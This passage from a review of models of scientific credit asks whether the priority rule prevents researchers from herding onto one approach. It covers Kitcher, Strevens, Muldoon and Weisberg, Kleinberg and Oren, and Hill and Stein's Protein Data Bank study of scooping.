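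The correction is larger when adding people raises the approaches' chances of success at very different rates. In one of Rubin and Schneider's examples, with 100 researchers, A needs 10 people for an even chance of success and B needs 50. The best split is 70 on A and 30 on B. Under Marge, only 39 would work on A, because beyond that point another person adds more to B's chance of success than to A's. Muldoon and Weisberg found something similar when they simulated Marge with two approaches that differed only in difficulty. In small communities everyone chose the easier approach, but in large enough communities most people chose the harder one.

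Credit for priority raises the number of people on A from 39 to 43 if each approach is equally likely to finish first, and to 70 if A would finish first about 92 per cent of the time. Even in the second case, the community loses little from a wrong split, since its chance of an answer is 0.91 with 39 people on A and 0.92 with 70.

All of this depends on the second success being nearly worthless. Strevens considers that typical of science, and it fits a race to find one structure or prove one theorem. But a second cure for a disease may help patients whom the first does not, as he notes in the later paper. If both successes have their full value, Marge already gives the best split and Priority sends too many people to A.

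### Who gets the credit within the winning approach

Strevens and Kitcher also differ over how researchers on the same approach share its credit, and in the example with 20 researchers this makes more difference than whether the community rewards runners-up. In a passage that Rubin and Schneider quote, Strevens assumes that each approach that earns a reward gets a fixed amount of prestige, "to be divided among the program's workers according to their contributions".

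If the people on A are equally able and do similar work, it seems they would get equal shares, which brings back Kitcher's lottery and its overcrowding. The community can reward marginal contributions out of a fixed prize, but only if it credits each person with what she added when she joined. The first person on A would then get about 13 times as much as the 14th. Pioneers may well get more credit than latecomers, but it would be a coincidence if the ratios matched what each person added.

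The next table compares the possibilities for the 20 researchers, assuming that the two approaches succeed or fail independently and that each is equally likely to finish first when both succeed.

| How researchers get credit | Number on A | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's best split, for comparison | 12.1 | 0.585 |
| Marginal contribution, first approach only | 11.6 | 0.585 |
| Marginal contribution, any success | 11.3 | 0.584 |
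| Equal shares, any success | 13.7 | 0.582 |
| Equal shares, first approach only | 14.9 | 0.575 |
| Everyone on A, for comparison | 20 | 0.491 |

Priority pulls people towards the stronger approach, A. This helps when researchers get credit for their marginal contributions, because A then has slightly too few people. When they share credit equally, A already has too many, and Priority makes the overcrowding worse. Strevens's case for the rule as a fine adjustment therefore depends on his assumption about how colleagues divide the credit.

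Credit for priority has a stronger case as a safeguard against severe herding. Every scheme in the table does far better than putting everyone on A, and the differences among them are small. Under all of them, an approach's total credit does not grow in proportion to the number of people on it, so the hundredth person to join cannot expect as much credit as the first.

### Paying too much for some questions and some people

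Kleinberg and Oren (2022), in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, study the same kind of competition with any number of projects. Each researcher chooses one project and has some probability of succeeding at it, independently of the other researchers. Those who succeed split the project's credit equally, and that credit equals the project's importance. The community wants to maximize the total importance of the projects solved.

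If the researchers are equally able, each person's expected credit is the project's expected value divided by the number of people on it. This is Kitcher's lottery with the prize scaled by importance, and it overcrowds projects for the same reason.

Kleinberg and Oren proved that the damage is limited, since the best possible allocation is worth at most twice as much as any stable one. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a student report that builds on the model, adds that the loss can reach a factor of 2 − 1/n for n equally able researchers.

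For example, suppose ten researchers can choose between one question worth 10 and nine questions worth 1 each, and each researcher is certain to solve whichever question she works on. If all ten work on the big question, each gets a credit of 1. Nobody would gain by moving to a small question, which is also worth 1. The community solves one question, worth 10, when it could have solved all ten, worth a total of 19.

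The guarantee assumes that each project has its own value and that these values add up, which fits projects on different questions better than rival approaches to one question. It also assumes that researchers have independent chances of success, so each researcher added to a project raises its chance of success by less than the one before. The guarantee therefore does not cover approaches that need a critical mass of researchers.

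Kleinberg and Oren then ask what would remove the remaining loss, and find two possible remedies among the things people often complain about in science. One is giving more credit for certain questions than they deserve. As *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarises this finding, communities may have to over-reward their key scientific challenges to make sure that someone solves them.

In the case of the ten researchers, the small questions need the extra credit. If the community raises the credit for each small question from 1 to 6, two people sharing the big question get only 5 each, so one of them leaves, and everyone ends up on a different question. In Kitcher's lottery, making the prize for a success on B 40 per cent larger than the prize for A moves the stable split from 14 and 6 to the best one, 11 and 9. A premium above about 56 per cent would send too many people to B.

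The other complaint is that famous researchers get credit that belongs to lesser-known colleagues, which Merton called the Matthew effect. Suppose the community ranks all researchers by fame, and when several people solve the same problem, the most famous of them gets nearly all the credit. A less famous researcher then earns credit only when everyone above her on that project fails, which is also when the community needs her. Her expected credit is therefore close to her marginal contribution beyond the people above her, and Kleinberg and Oren show that a steep enough ranking makes every stable allocation optimal. Among the ten researchers, the most famous would take the big question, and the others would work on something else because they could expect almost no credit there.

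These results show only that unequal credit can help. The premium for a question has to be about the right size, and researchers' fame has to be steeply graded. Carmon and colleagues point out that computing these corrections takes centralized processing, and no one in science sets prestige centrally. A field that over-rewards its most fashionable question, which already has too many people working on it, would make the crowding worse.

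### The cost of being scooped

Carmon and colleagues look for a correction that needs no central planner. Researchers hate being scooped, or having someone else solve their problem first, but the basic model leaves out the lost work and the disappointment. They therefore subtract a penalty from a researcher's credit, proportional to the project's importance and to the chance that someone else on the project succeeds.

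The penalty makes a crowded project less attractive, partly offsetting the excess credit that equal sharing gives the people on it. For equally able researchers who each settle on a single project, it lowers the worst-case factor from 2 to below 1.5, so a stable allocation achieves at least two thirds of the best possible value. In Kitcher's lottery, a penalty worth 6 per cent of the prize is enough to move the split from 14 and 6 to 11 and 9.

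For researchers of differing ability, Carmon and colleagues could prove only a factor of 2.5, which is worse than the limit without a penalty. They think their proof is loose, and their simulations of 50 researchers and 100 projects support this. In the simulations, the penalty clearly improved the allocation when researchers differed in ability and made it nearly optimal when they were equally able.

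Their results are much worse if the community gives full credit to everyone who makes the same discovery. Crowding then doesn't reduce a researcher's credit, so she picks whichever project gives her the best chance of earning it, regardless of what others are doing, and the resulting loss has no upper limit.

Slightly less generous credit does not solve the problem. Suppose ten researchers face ten questions, and any of them can solve any question. One question is worth 1.12 and the others are worth 1 each. If several people solve the same question, each gets 90 per cent of its full credit. When all ten work on the best question, each gets 1.008, which is more than the 1 they would get for solving a question nobody else is working on, so they all stay and the community solves only one of the ten questions.

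Carmon and colleagues suspect that such large pile-ups are rare because researchers have a strong incentive to avoid them. That suggests researchers lose a good deal of credit when their work is duplicated. Yet Carmon and colleagues say that, in their experience, two groups that publish very similar results at nearly the same time do not each lose half the credit, because papers that cite one group are likely to cite the other.

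## Checking the assumptions behind the priority argument

The argument that priority guards against herding has so far assumed that researchers can count the people working on each approach, agree on how likely each approach is to work, and expect whoever makes a discovery first to get the credit. Real researchers meet these conditions only roughly. We therefore need to know how far the division of researchers among approaches shifts when a condition fails, and whether it shifts towards herding.

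### Knowing who works on what

An egoist in Kitcher's lottery leaves a crowded approach because she can see that it is crowded. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that most scientists can see this. People know what their own lab and regular contacts are doing, but a subfield usually has too many researchers and projects for anyone to keep track of them all. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that the search for the structure of DNA was an exception, because so few people were involved.

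To test the assumption, they scattered 500 simulated scientists, or agents, at random over a square of 35 by 35 units whose opposite edges joined up (a torus). Distance on the square represented how readily two agents communicated, and each agent could see only those within a set radius. The agents started on one of two projects, chosen at random, and then took turns. On her turn, an agent counted the people she could see on each project, worked out where she would add more to the chance of success, and moved there if she wasn't there already. Both projects had the same ceiling and payoff, but one was harder, meaning it needed more people to get near its ceiling.

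With a radius of about 24 units, all the agents could see each other, and most chose the harder project, as they should in a field of 500. As the radius shrank, more of them chose the easier one. At 12 units or less a majority did, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder project.

This happens partly because each agent considers only the others she can see. A circle with a radius of 12 units covers about 37 per cent of the square, so she sees roughly 185 of the 500 agents. With a radius of 7 she sees about 63 and chooses as if they were the whole field, and a field that small should concentrate on the easier project. When Muldoon and Weisberg packed the agents more densely, the radius had to be much smaller before they concentrated on that project.

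### Agreeing on the odds

In another set of simulations, Muldoon and Weisberg let the agents see everyone but disagree about how easy the projects were. Each agent drew her own estimates from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the true values. As the spread of estimates widened, the share of the 500 agents who ended up on the wrong project rose from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent and then to 7 per cent. When the easier project was twice as easy as before, the shares were just over 2, just over 4 and nearly 12 per cent. In every case too many agents were on the easier project.

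These percentages make the damage look worse than it is. By Muldoon and Weisberg's formula, the best split in the 7 per cent case is about 292 agents on the harder project and 208 on the easier one. Moving 35 agents from the harder project to the easier one lowers the harder project's chance of success from 99.7 to 99.4 per cent of its ceiling and slightly raises the easier project's chance. The disagreement behind this small loss was also extreme. At the widest spread, about one agent in six would believe that adding people made the harder project less likely to succeed.

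With only 50 agents, the error reversed. Even at the narrowest spread, about 17 per cent of the agents were wrongly on the harder project. This is probably because most agents in such a small field belong on the easier project, so mistaken estimates mostly move them off it.

Muldoon and Weisberg also combined the two problems. When agents with varied beliefs had a radius between 24 and 9 units, they crowded onto the easier project more than with either problem alone. Between 9 and 5 units, the split between the projects improved. Short-sighted agents overrate what they would add to the easier project, but some also wrongly think the harder project is easy and join it, so the two errors partly cancel.

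### Whether priority makes the crowding worse

Muldoon and Weisberg report that ignorance also puts too many people on the approach with the higher ceiling when two approaches are equally easy. Priority favours that approach further, so they expect it to draw far too many people there, perhaps leaving nobody on the weaker approach. They argue for this but did not simulate it, since their agents earned credit for their marginal contributions, under Marge, rather than for being first.

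We can roughly check this with the example of 20 researchers. Suppose each researcher sees the same share of the people working on A as of those working on B, and ignores anyone they don't see. Suppose also that the two approaches succeed or fail independently, and that each is equally likely to finish first if both succeed.

| Share of colleagues each researcher sees | On A under Marge | Chance of an answer | On A under Priority | Chance of an answer |
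|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.3 | 0.584 | 11.6 | 0.585 |
| Half | 12.6 | 0.585 | 13.2 | 0.584 |
| A quarter | 15.1 | 0.574 | 16.4 | 0.562 |
| 15 per cent | 18.5 | 0.527 | 20 | 0.491 |

Priority sends more people to A than Marge does in every row, although with full information this is a slight improvement. Researchers who see half of their colleagues do about as well as those who see everyone. When they see only a quarter, the loss is noticeable but modest. At 15 per cent, Marge keeps one or two people on B and Priority keeps none, which is the outcome Muldoon and Weisberg feared. They seem to be right about the direction, but the harm is serious only when researchers see very few of their colleagues.

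A defender of priority can also object that a sensible researcher wouldn't ignore the colleagues she can't see. She would treat the people she knows as a sample and extrapolate to the whole field. Muldoon and Weisberg rejected this reply for two reasons. The sample would be biased, because people in the same laboratory tend to work on similar things. She would also need to know the size of the field, and conference attendance and society membership are poor guides to that.

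Misjudging the size of the field seems to be the lesser problem, because researchers in the example lose almost nothing when they undercount it by half. If colleagues share credit equally, the size may not matter, because when both approaches are near their ceilings, Kitcher's lottery divides people in proportion to those ceilings. A researcher who sees only a tenth of each group still gets the comparison right, as long as a tenth is enough to bring an approach near its ceiling.

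Bias in the sample is harder to answer, but it doesn't obviously cause herding. Someone whose whole laboratory works on A will think A is more crowded than it is, which should make her more eager to leave. Needless switching seems more likely than herding.

### Strevens on how the rule can fail

Two years after Muldoon and Weisberg attacked his argument, Strevens took up the problem himself in *Herding and the quest for credit*. He writes in the abstract that, if all goes well, scientists will explore promising new ideas and ignore unpromising ones, and fashionable ideas that already have too many people working on them will attract no more. He then considers several ways priority could fail to do this and allow herding.

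The paper appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology* on herding among economists. *Methodology, Systemic Risk, and the Economics Profession*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, recounts how critics had attacked the profession after the financial crisis, partly over its research incentives.

One cause of herding that Strevens discusses is a bias towards what he calls a "predictive program", which attracts a larger share of scientists than its intrinsic merits warrant. He allows that a "braking effect" may reduce this bias, but argues that some herding remains because the effect cannot undo the bias.

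In Kitcher's lottery, competition for credit can limit the effect of a shared bias without removing it. Suppose all 20 researchers overrate approach A, believing its ceiling is 0.6 when it is 0.5. The stable split then moves from 14 people on A to 15. Each person who joins A reduces the expected credit for everyone working on it, so the mistake doesn't draw everyone in, but it still adds one person to a group that was already too large.

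Strevens measures herding against the choices of an imagined Superintendent, who has the same role as Kitcher's ruler. Real funders have some of her power. The US National Science Foundation sponsors schemes to attract scientists to neglected areas, and grant money determines where young researchers can find positions. Strevens calls this power "minuscule" compared with the Superintendent's. If he is right, funders cannot be relied on to correct the split when credit fails to.

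### When partial results earn credit

The simple models treat a discovery as an indivisible prize, but academics usually publish partial results and collect credit for them along the way. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) examines what difference this makes by modelling scientists who can either join a race to solve a big problem or carry on with their everyday research.

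They start with a race in which only the full solution earns credit. Three scholars of ancient languages, Alice, Bob and Carol, could try to decode symbols from an Australian cave. Their abilities, which include their equipment and funding, are 10, 5 and 4. Each scholar's chance of finishing first is their share of the total ability in the race. The solution is worth 20, and joining costs each person 4. Everyone in the race also gives up other work. Stronger groups give up more each day but finish sooner, so the group's total expected loss from this is 5, whoever joins.

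The group therefore expects a net 15, which its members share in proportion to ability before subtracting the joining cost. If Alice and Bob race, they expect 10 and 5, or 6 and 1 after the joining cost. Carol would expect 15 × 4/19, or about 3.2, which is less than the joining cost, so she stays out. Alice and Carol could also race while Bob stays out, but Bergstrom and colleagues think this less plausible because Bob is stronger than Carol. They prove that, in the outcome they consider most plausible, the most able scientists enter and everyone below some cut-off stays out.

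So far this supports the case for priority, because a strong field of competitors discourages others from joining. But scientists may not stop joining at the point that is best for society. They consider their chance of winning rather than how much sooner society would get the answer if they joined, and Bergstrom and colleagues show that either too many or too few may enter.

Their example of partial results has two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, with abilities of 10 and 6. A bacterium has spread from songbirds to domestic ducks and geese. The first step is to sequence its genome to find the mutations responsible, which earns a credit of 60. The second is to work out how the mutations act, which earns 30. Both scientists join the sequencing race, and whoever wins publishes at once.

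With the lost work subtracted, the remaining stage is worth 15 to the people who enter it. Elton's share would be 15 × 6/16, or about 5.6. If entering costs 5, he carries on. If it costs 6, he drops out, and Daniela finishes alone in 1.5 units of time on average, instead of the 0.94 the two of them would need.

Now suppose neither scientist can publish until both stages are complete. Elton can't collect the credit for sequencing and leave, so he stays to the end. The answer arrives after 2.31 units of time on average, compared with 2.44 when they share, even though they duplicate some work. Open sharing is slower here because it makes it easy for Elton to leave.

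Bergstrom and colleagues also calculate that society is better off without sharing, at 55.28 compared with 51.03. This result is hard to reproduce from the inputs they give. Without sharing, both scientists work until the end and both pay for the second stage, and the extra costs appear to outweigh a small gain in speed. The example better supports the claim about who drops out. Bergstrom and colleagues note a similar pattern in an experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani, in which more people took part when competitors did not disclose partial results.

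Sharing looks much better in a model where nobody can drop out. In *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018) modelled researchers working through the subtasks of a large project, with credit for each solution going to the first to publish it. In a long chain of equally hard steps, keeping results secret can multiply the time needed to finish by a factor proportional to the number of researchers. If credit is roughly proportional to difficulty, immediate sharing is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by holding back while the others share. The philosopher Remco Heesen later proved that this equilibrium is the only one in such a model, according to an abstract on PhilPeople.

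Banerjee and colleagues also found that sharing puts all the researchers on the same subtask at any given time, which they call herding. Herding does no harm when the project needs every subtask and two equally able people work twice as fast as one. It could do a lot of harm when there are rival approaches and each added researcher speeds up the work less than the last. Credit for partial results can therefore speed up work on one approach while giving researchers little reason to start another.

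### Agreeing on who was first

In Strevens's model of the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery automatically gets the credit. Rubin and Schneider point out that no central body assigns it. Scientists hear about a discovery from different people and associate a name with it, and the discoverer becomes famous once most of them associate it with the same name.

The wrong person can get the credit even when everyone is trying to credit whoever was first. Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had developed a more general model in his dissertation about twenty years earlier and published it in the same journal one issue before Schelling. Schelling then wrote an accessible book, and readers learned the idea from him. In physics, Grete Hermann found a flaw in 1935 in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no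 deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell got the credit for finding it again in 1964, when physicists were ready to listen.

Rubin and Schneider simulated contests of this kind in networks of 100 scientists. Newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many links, so the earliest members end up the best connected. Two scientists then make the same discovery at the same time. The others learn of it one by one and credit the discoverer whose news reaches them first. A discoverer needs credit from two thirds of the community to win; otherwise the contest is a tie. Well-connected scientists won more often simply because their news travelled faster.

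This puts groups that entered a field late at a disadvantage, even if nobody is prejudiced and everyone is equally able. When a member of the established group competed with a member of the newer one, the established scientist won 42.3 per cent of the time and lost 16.7 per cent. The disadvantage disappeared when Rubin and Schneider let old members retire and the newer group grow to half the field, but it could last indefinitely when the newer group levelled off at a tenth of the field and people strongly preferred links with their own group.

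They then let newcomers choose between two research programmes based on the chance of success and how often members of their own group had recently won credit in each. The community started at the best split, 70 and 30 in their example with 100 researchers, but quickly drifted away from it because people went where scientists like them had been getting credit.

The result is less damaging to the priority argument than it sounds. Rubin and Schneider measured how far the community was from the best split, but not in which direction, so the drift is not necessarily herding. In their example, drift also does little harm unless it goes far towards the weaker programme. Putting all 100 people on the better programme lowers the chance of an answer only from 0.92 to 0.91, while putting just 10 on it lowers the chance to 0.82.

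In other fields the effect could be helpful or harmful. A little-known researcher might avoid a programme full of famous people because one of them would probably get the credit for anything she found. That would counteract herding if the programme were overcrowded, but Rubin and Schneider warn that it could also leave too many people working on a poor one.

### Surviving long enough to take risks

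In the example with 20 people, a researcher alone on approach B has about a one in 18 chance of success. Only average credit counts in Kitcher's lottery, so a small chance of a whole prize can be as good as a larger chance of a share. But the researcher may need a result before her next job application. A field could lose its risk-takers this way even if the gamble was good on average.

O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated this as selection among 100 laboratories, about half of them conservative and half risk-taking at the start. Conservative laboratories succeeded 80 per cent of the time and earned 1 unit of credit per success. Risk-taking laboratories succeeded less often, and some never did, but they earned between 2 and 20 units per success. In each round, one of the older laboratories closed, and a student from a laboratory that had accumulated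 a lot of credit opened a new one in the same style.

Risk-taking could survive even when it earned less credit on average than conservative research. In one set of runs, where a risky success was worth 10 units, the average risk-taking laboratory earned about 0.5 units a round and the average conservative one earned 0.8, yet each style took over about equally often. Credit varies more among risk-taking laboratories, so the best of them have more than any conservative laboratory, and the laboratories with the most credit place the students.

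Stronger competition helped the risk-takers further, because then only the top laboratories reproduced. The philosopher Kyle Stanford had suggested instead that competition for posts makes science more conservative. O'Connor notes that both could be true, since competition may make individual scientists more cautious while also selecting for the students of those whose risks succeeded.

Risk-taking suffered in her simulations because success was hard to pass on. A student can learn to document salamanders as her supervisor did, but Einstein's students could not count on repeating his successes. When a risky success was worth 7 units and students of risk-takers started again with a new chance of success, conservative laboratories usually took over. The more reliably students inherited their supervisor's chance of success, the more often risk-taking won. Higher rewards could make up for poor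 inheritance, as they did in the runs with 10 units, where students inherited none of their supervisor's chance of success.

O'Connor uses the simulations to show what could happen. They leave out the pressure on young researchers to publish within a few years, which is probably the most direct threat to the lone researcher on B. Her distinction between risky and conservative work also differs from the distinction between neglected and popular approaches. A neglected approach may yield steady minor papers, while the people on a popular one may all be attempting the same unlikely breakthrough.

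Even researchers who survive may not take the right mixture of risks. Heesen asks in *The credit incentive to be a maverick* whether credit can produce a good balance between scientists who aim for great impact and scientists who prefer safer work. He assumes that each scientist faces a trade-off between a project's chance of success, p, its impact if it succeeds, c, and the speed at which she can finish such projects, λ(p, c). If credit is proportional to impact, she earns

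c · p · λ(p, c)

per unit of time. Heesen assumes that aiming for more impact or more certainty costs speed, and that these costs increase the further she goes. He proves that each scientist then has exactly one best choice. In his example, one scientist does best with a 0.52 chance of success and an impact of 0.38, and another does best with those two numbers reversed.

How many people take big risks therefore depends on what each scientist is good at, and Heesen sees no reason why that should match what the field needs. A funder could reward high impact more than proportionally. If credit depended on the square of impact, the two scientists would raise their impact to 0.53 and 0.64. But both would move in the same direction, so the funder could not easily raise the share of risk-takers from 30 to 60 per cent without also affecting the others. The change would also depart from the proportional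 credit that Strevens recommends for dividing people among research problems.

Heesen's model leaves out the feature that Kitcher's mainly depends on, which is that a scientist's expected credit varies with what others are doing. In Heesen's model, she therefore gains nothing by avoiding a crowd, and nobody ever scoops her. If bold projects became less rewarding as more people tried them, credit might regulate the mix of bold and safe projects after all. Still, his result is a good reason not to assume that a reward that spreads people across approaches also gives a field the right amount of risk.

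Several of these failures lead towards herding, but others lead away from it or have no fixed direction.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know who works on what | They see only a small part of the field | Too many on the easier or stronger approach |
| They agree on the odds | Their estimates vary | Slightly too many on the easier approach in a large field, and too many on the harder one in a small field |
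| They judge approaches on their merits | A bias favours one programme | Too many on that programme, though thinner credit limits the excess |
| Only the full discovery earns credit | Partial results earn credit too | Too few on hard stages that earn little credit |
| Whoever was first gets the credit | Credit goes to the better-connected discoverer | Either way |
| Risk-takers last long enough to succeed | Their students cannot repeat their success | Too little risky work, unless success pays very well |
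| Credit produces the right mixture of risks | The mixture depends on what individuals are good at | Either way |

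## Measuring the reward for being first and its effects

In most of the models so far, whoever finishes second gets little or nothing. Economists have usually assumed that real science works this way, but they have had little evidence because races are hard to find in publication records. Losers often drop the project, and in most fields two papers on the same question differ too much for anyone to say that one beat the other.

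Structural biology is an unusually good field for measuring the reward for being first. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, mostly proteins, and each protein has one right answer. They solve about nine in ten by the same method: they grow the protein into crystals, expose the crystals to X-rays and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. Journals require them to deposit the finished structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, which keeps it secret until the paper comes out or, if none does, for a year. The archive therefore holds a dated record of finished projects, including those that were never published.

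The economists Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find races. They counted it as a race when two teams separately deposited structures of the same protein, or a very similar one, before either structure became public. The team whose structure became public first won. The losers had already finished, so they would presumably have received the credit if the winners had been slower.

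There were 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. In one, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before the Leiden team did, and the archive released Irvine's structure two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over the next five years. Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39 over the same period.

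### What the runner-up loses

| Outcome | Winners | Effect of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Paper published | 88 per cent | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Paper in one of the top ten journals | 32 per cent | 6 points lower, or about a fifth |
| Citations in five years | 29 | 21 per cent fewer |
| Paper among the most cited tenth of its year | 15 per cent | 3.6 points lower, or about a quarter |

In an average race between two papers, the winner gets 56 of every 100 citations the pair receives, and the loser gets 44. Under a winner-takes-all rule, the winner would get all 100.

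The winners differed slightly from the losers. For example, 28 per cent of the winners came from one of the world's top 50 universities, compared with 22 per cent of the losers. Such differences don't seem to explain the citation gap, because adjusting for them hardly changed the estimates, and in races between equally well-known teams the winners still got about 55 per cent of the citations.

Most of the reward for being first comes from journal editors and reviewers. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the losing paper got 16 per cent fewer citations, but only 4 per cent fewer when both were in the same journal. Losing papers sometimes appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90 per cent of those were already under review when the rival structure came out.

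The gap also grows with the delay. Losers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's had no fewer citations, while those about eight months behind had half as many. Some of the slower teams may have been weaker in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole gap.

A team's reputation affects its share of citations more than finishing first does. The team that finished first got 65 per cent of the two teams' citations when it was well known and its rival was not, but only 46 per cent when the reverse was true. These figures imply that finishing first raises a team's share about 5 points above an even split, and being better known raises it about 10.

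Losing also seems to affect scientists' later work. Over the next five years, the losers were about 6 per cent less likely to publish another structure, and their later papers received 20 per cent fewer citations. The drop in citations was 34 per cent for people who had been publishing for seven years or less and 16 per cent for everyone else. Some of it must come from people who stopped publishing, since they count as having no citations. After ten years the estimates are smaller and too imprecise to show whether the harm lasts.

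The penalty for losing is probably larger than these figures suggest, because teams that gave up before depositing anything left no record. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Those that carried on, presumably the more determined ones, received 28 per cent fewer citations than the winners.

### What a smaller premium means for crowding

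In Kitcher's lottery, people leave a crowded approach because they would have to share its prize. Hill and Stein instead measured the priority premium, the extra credit the first team gets over the second. They did not measure how much credit the winner lost because another team had finished too.

Suppose two equally able teams work on the same problem and both finish. If the total credit is fixed, each team can expect half of it on average, whether the split is 100 and 0 or 56 and 44. A smaller premium for being first then reduces each team's risk but not the number of teams competing. If instead the winner gets as much credit as it would have got alone and the runner-up gets 79 per cent of that, each team can expect about 90 per cent of the full credit. Having a rival then reduces a team's expected credit by only about 10 per cent, so teams have little reason to avoid one.

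The example of 20 researchers, with ceilings of 0.5 for approach A and 0.3 for approach B, shows how much this matters. Its return function fits a simple story in which A is sound with probability 0.5 and, if it is sound, each person working on it has an 18 per cent chance of finishing, independently of the others. If a(n) is A's chance of success with n people on it, and every runner-up gets a share s of a full prize, each person on A expects

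(1 − s) · a(n)/n + s · 0.5 · 0.18

The first part is Kitcher's lottery. The second is credit that she gets whether or not anyone beats her, so it doesn't shrink as more people join. The table assumes that everyone starts on A and that the two approaches cannot both succeed.

| Runner-up's credit as a share of the winner's | On A | On B | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 6 | 0.679 |
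| 0.20 | 16 | 4 | 0.645 |
| 0.41 | 19 | 1 | 0.543 |
| 0.79 | 20 | 0 | 0.491 |

Once runners-up get more than about 45 per cent of the winner's credit, nobody leaves A. The measured share of 79 per cent is well above that threshold, and the 50 per cent that remains after an eight-month delay is also above it. At 79 per cent, nobody would leave A for B unless B's ceiling were above about 0.42, which is nearly as high as A's. Under winner-takes-all, B's ceiling would only have to be above 0.135.

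Structural biology probably lies between a fixed amount of credit and this second case, since some readers cite only one of the two papers and others cite both. Losing also causes harms that citations to the paper don't measure, such as abandoned work and damage to a career. Even so, the case for credit as a safeguard depends heavily on duplicated work reducing everyone's credit, and a gap between first and second place does not show that it does.

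People also choose projects according to what they expect to lose if someone beats them, and structural biologists in one survey were too pessimistic about this. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them about a promising project they had just finished. On average, respondents thought they had a 27 per cent chance of losing a race between submitting the paper and publishing it. In the archive, the chance was 3 per cent, or 8 per cent for the most comparable projects. Respondents gave a beaten paper a 67 per cent chance of publication, compared with the true figure of 85 per cent, and expected it to get 41 citations for every 100 that the winner got. Only 9 per cent of the people contacted replied, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, but the errors are large.

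In the table, a share of 0.41 is just low enough to send one person to B. Exaggerated fear of being scooped might therefore be preventing some of the herding that the priority rule is supposed to prevent. Hill and Stein hope their results will reassure scientists. That would probably be good for the scientists, but in this example it would send the last person on B back to A.

### Hurrying or moving elsewhere

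A researcher who fears losing a race can switch to a less crowded project or work faster on her current one. Hill and Stein (2025) studied the second response in *Race to the Bottom*, using the same archive.

In their model, a scientist decides how much to invest in getting a project started and then how long, m, to spend on it. The project has a potential value P, and its quality, Q(m), rises with the time she spends. If π is her chance of finishing first, f is the winner's share of the credit and s is the runner-up's, then she expects

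e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [πf + (1 − π)s]

The first term means that she values credit less the longer she has to wait for it. Working longer raises the quality but lowers her chance of finishing first. The bigger the gap between f and s, the more she loses by delaying, so the sooner she stops. Valuable projects also attract more investment, so they are more likely to have rivals. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

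To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from what scientists could have known beforehand, such as its type, the species it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. The estimate is rough, explaining only about 18 per cent of the variation in how papers rank by citations. Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race, with the chance rising from about 6 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on work that usually took 1.8 years after collecting the X-ray data. The structures of these proteins scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index based on how detailed the data were and how well the model fitted them.

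Important proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule barely changed the result, but the better check is a comparison with structural genomics groups. These consortia, many of them publicly funded, aim to cover as many kinds of protein as they can. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other researchers, so they had less reason to worry about being first. They spent slightly longer on the promising proteins, and the quality of their structures fell much less than that of other researchers. By this comparison, competition accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.7 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider that a cautious estimate, because the consortia may compete a little too.

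Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. Among 309 structural biologists, those told to imagine that a rival was probably working on the same project said they would finish it in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they probably had no rival. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on an index of planned checks. When Hill and Stein put the same questions to 8,237 researchers across several fields, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in most of them. The answers concern imaginary projects, and under a tenth of the people contacted completed the survey, but the results agree with the archive data.

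A premium for being first does not by itself show that researchers spread out across projects. The experiment asked people how long they would take and what they would check, so participants could not say they would choose a different project. The higher rate of races over promising proteins also doesn't show whether researchers spread out as they should, because Kitcher's ruler would put more people on a better project too, and Hill and Stein do not estimate how many there should be. They mention that competition may draw too many people into promising areas, but leave that question to other research.

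The consortia worked on neglected proteins. Their typical protein had about two earlier papers on it, compared with about seven for other researchers, and they were in races less than half as often. But covering neglected proteins was their mission, and funders paid them to do it. Their record shows that an organisation can deliberately spread out its work. It isn't evidence that competition for credit would have had the same effect.

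There is better evidence that people change direction after they lose. Hill and Stein found this among teams that had not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to release their work than teams that had already deposited. Their papers more often included several structures and more often mentioned a protein's function or mechanism in the title. Many teams also used the winning structure as a starting point for their own model. This is a useful way to salvage duplicated work, but the duplication has already happened by then, and the teams mostly moved to related questions about the same protein.

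In the early days of structural biology, researchers had a more direct way of avoiding duplication. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others would usually leave that protein alone, which also removed the need to hurry. This custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, and researchers became secretive about their projects. It had depended on researchers knowing who was working on what, and Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that this is possible in a large field.

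### Rushed work and unchecked findings

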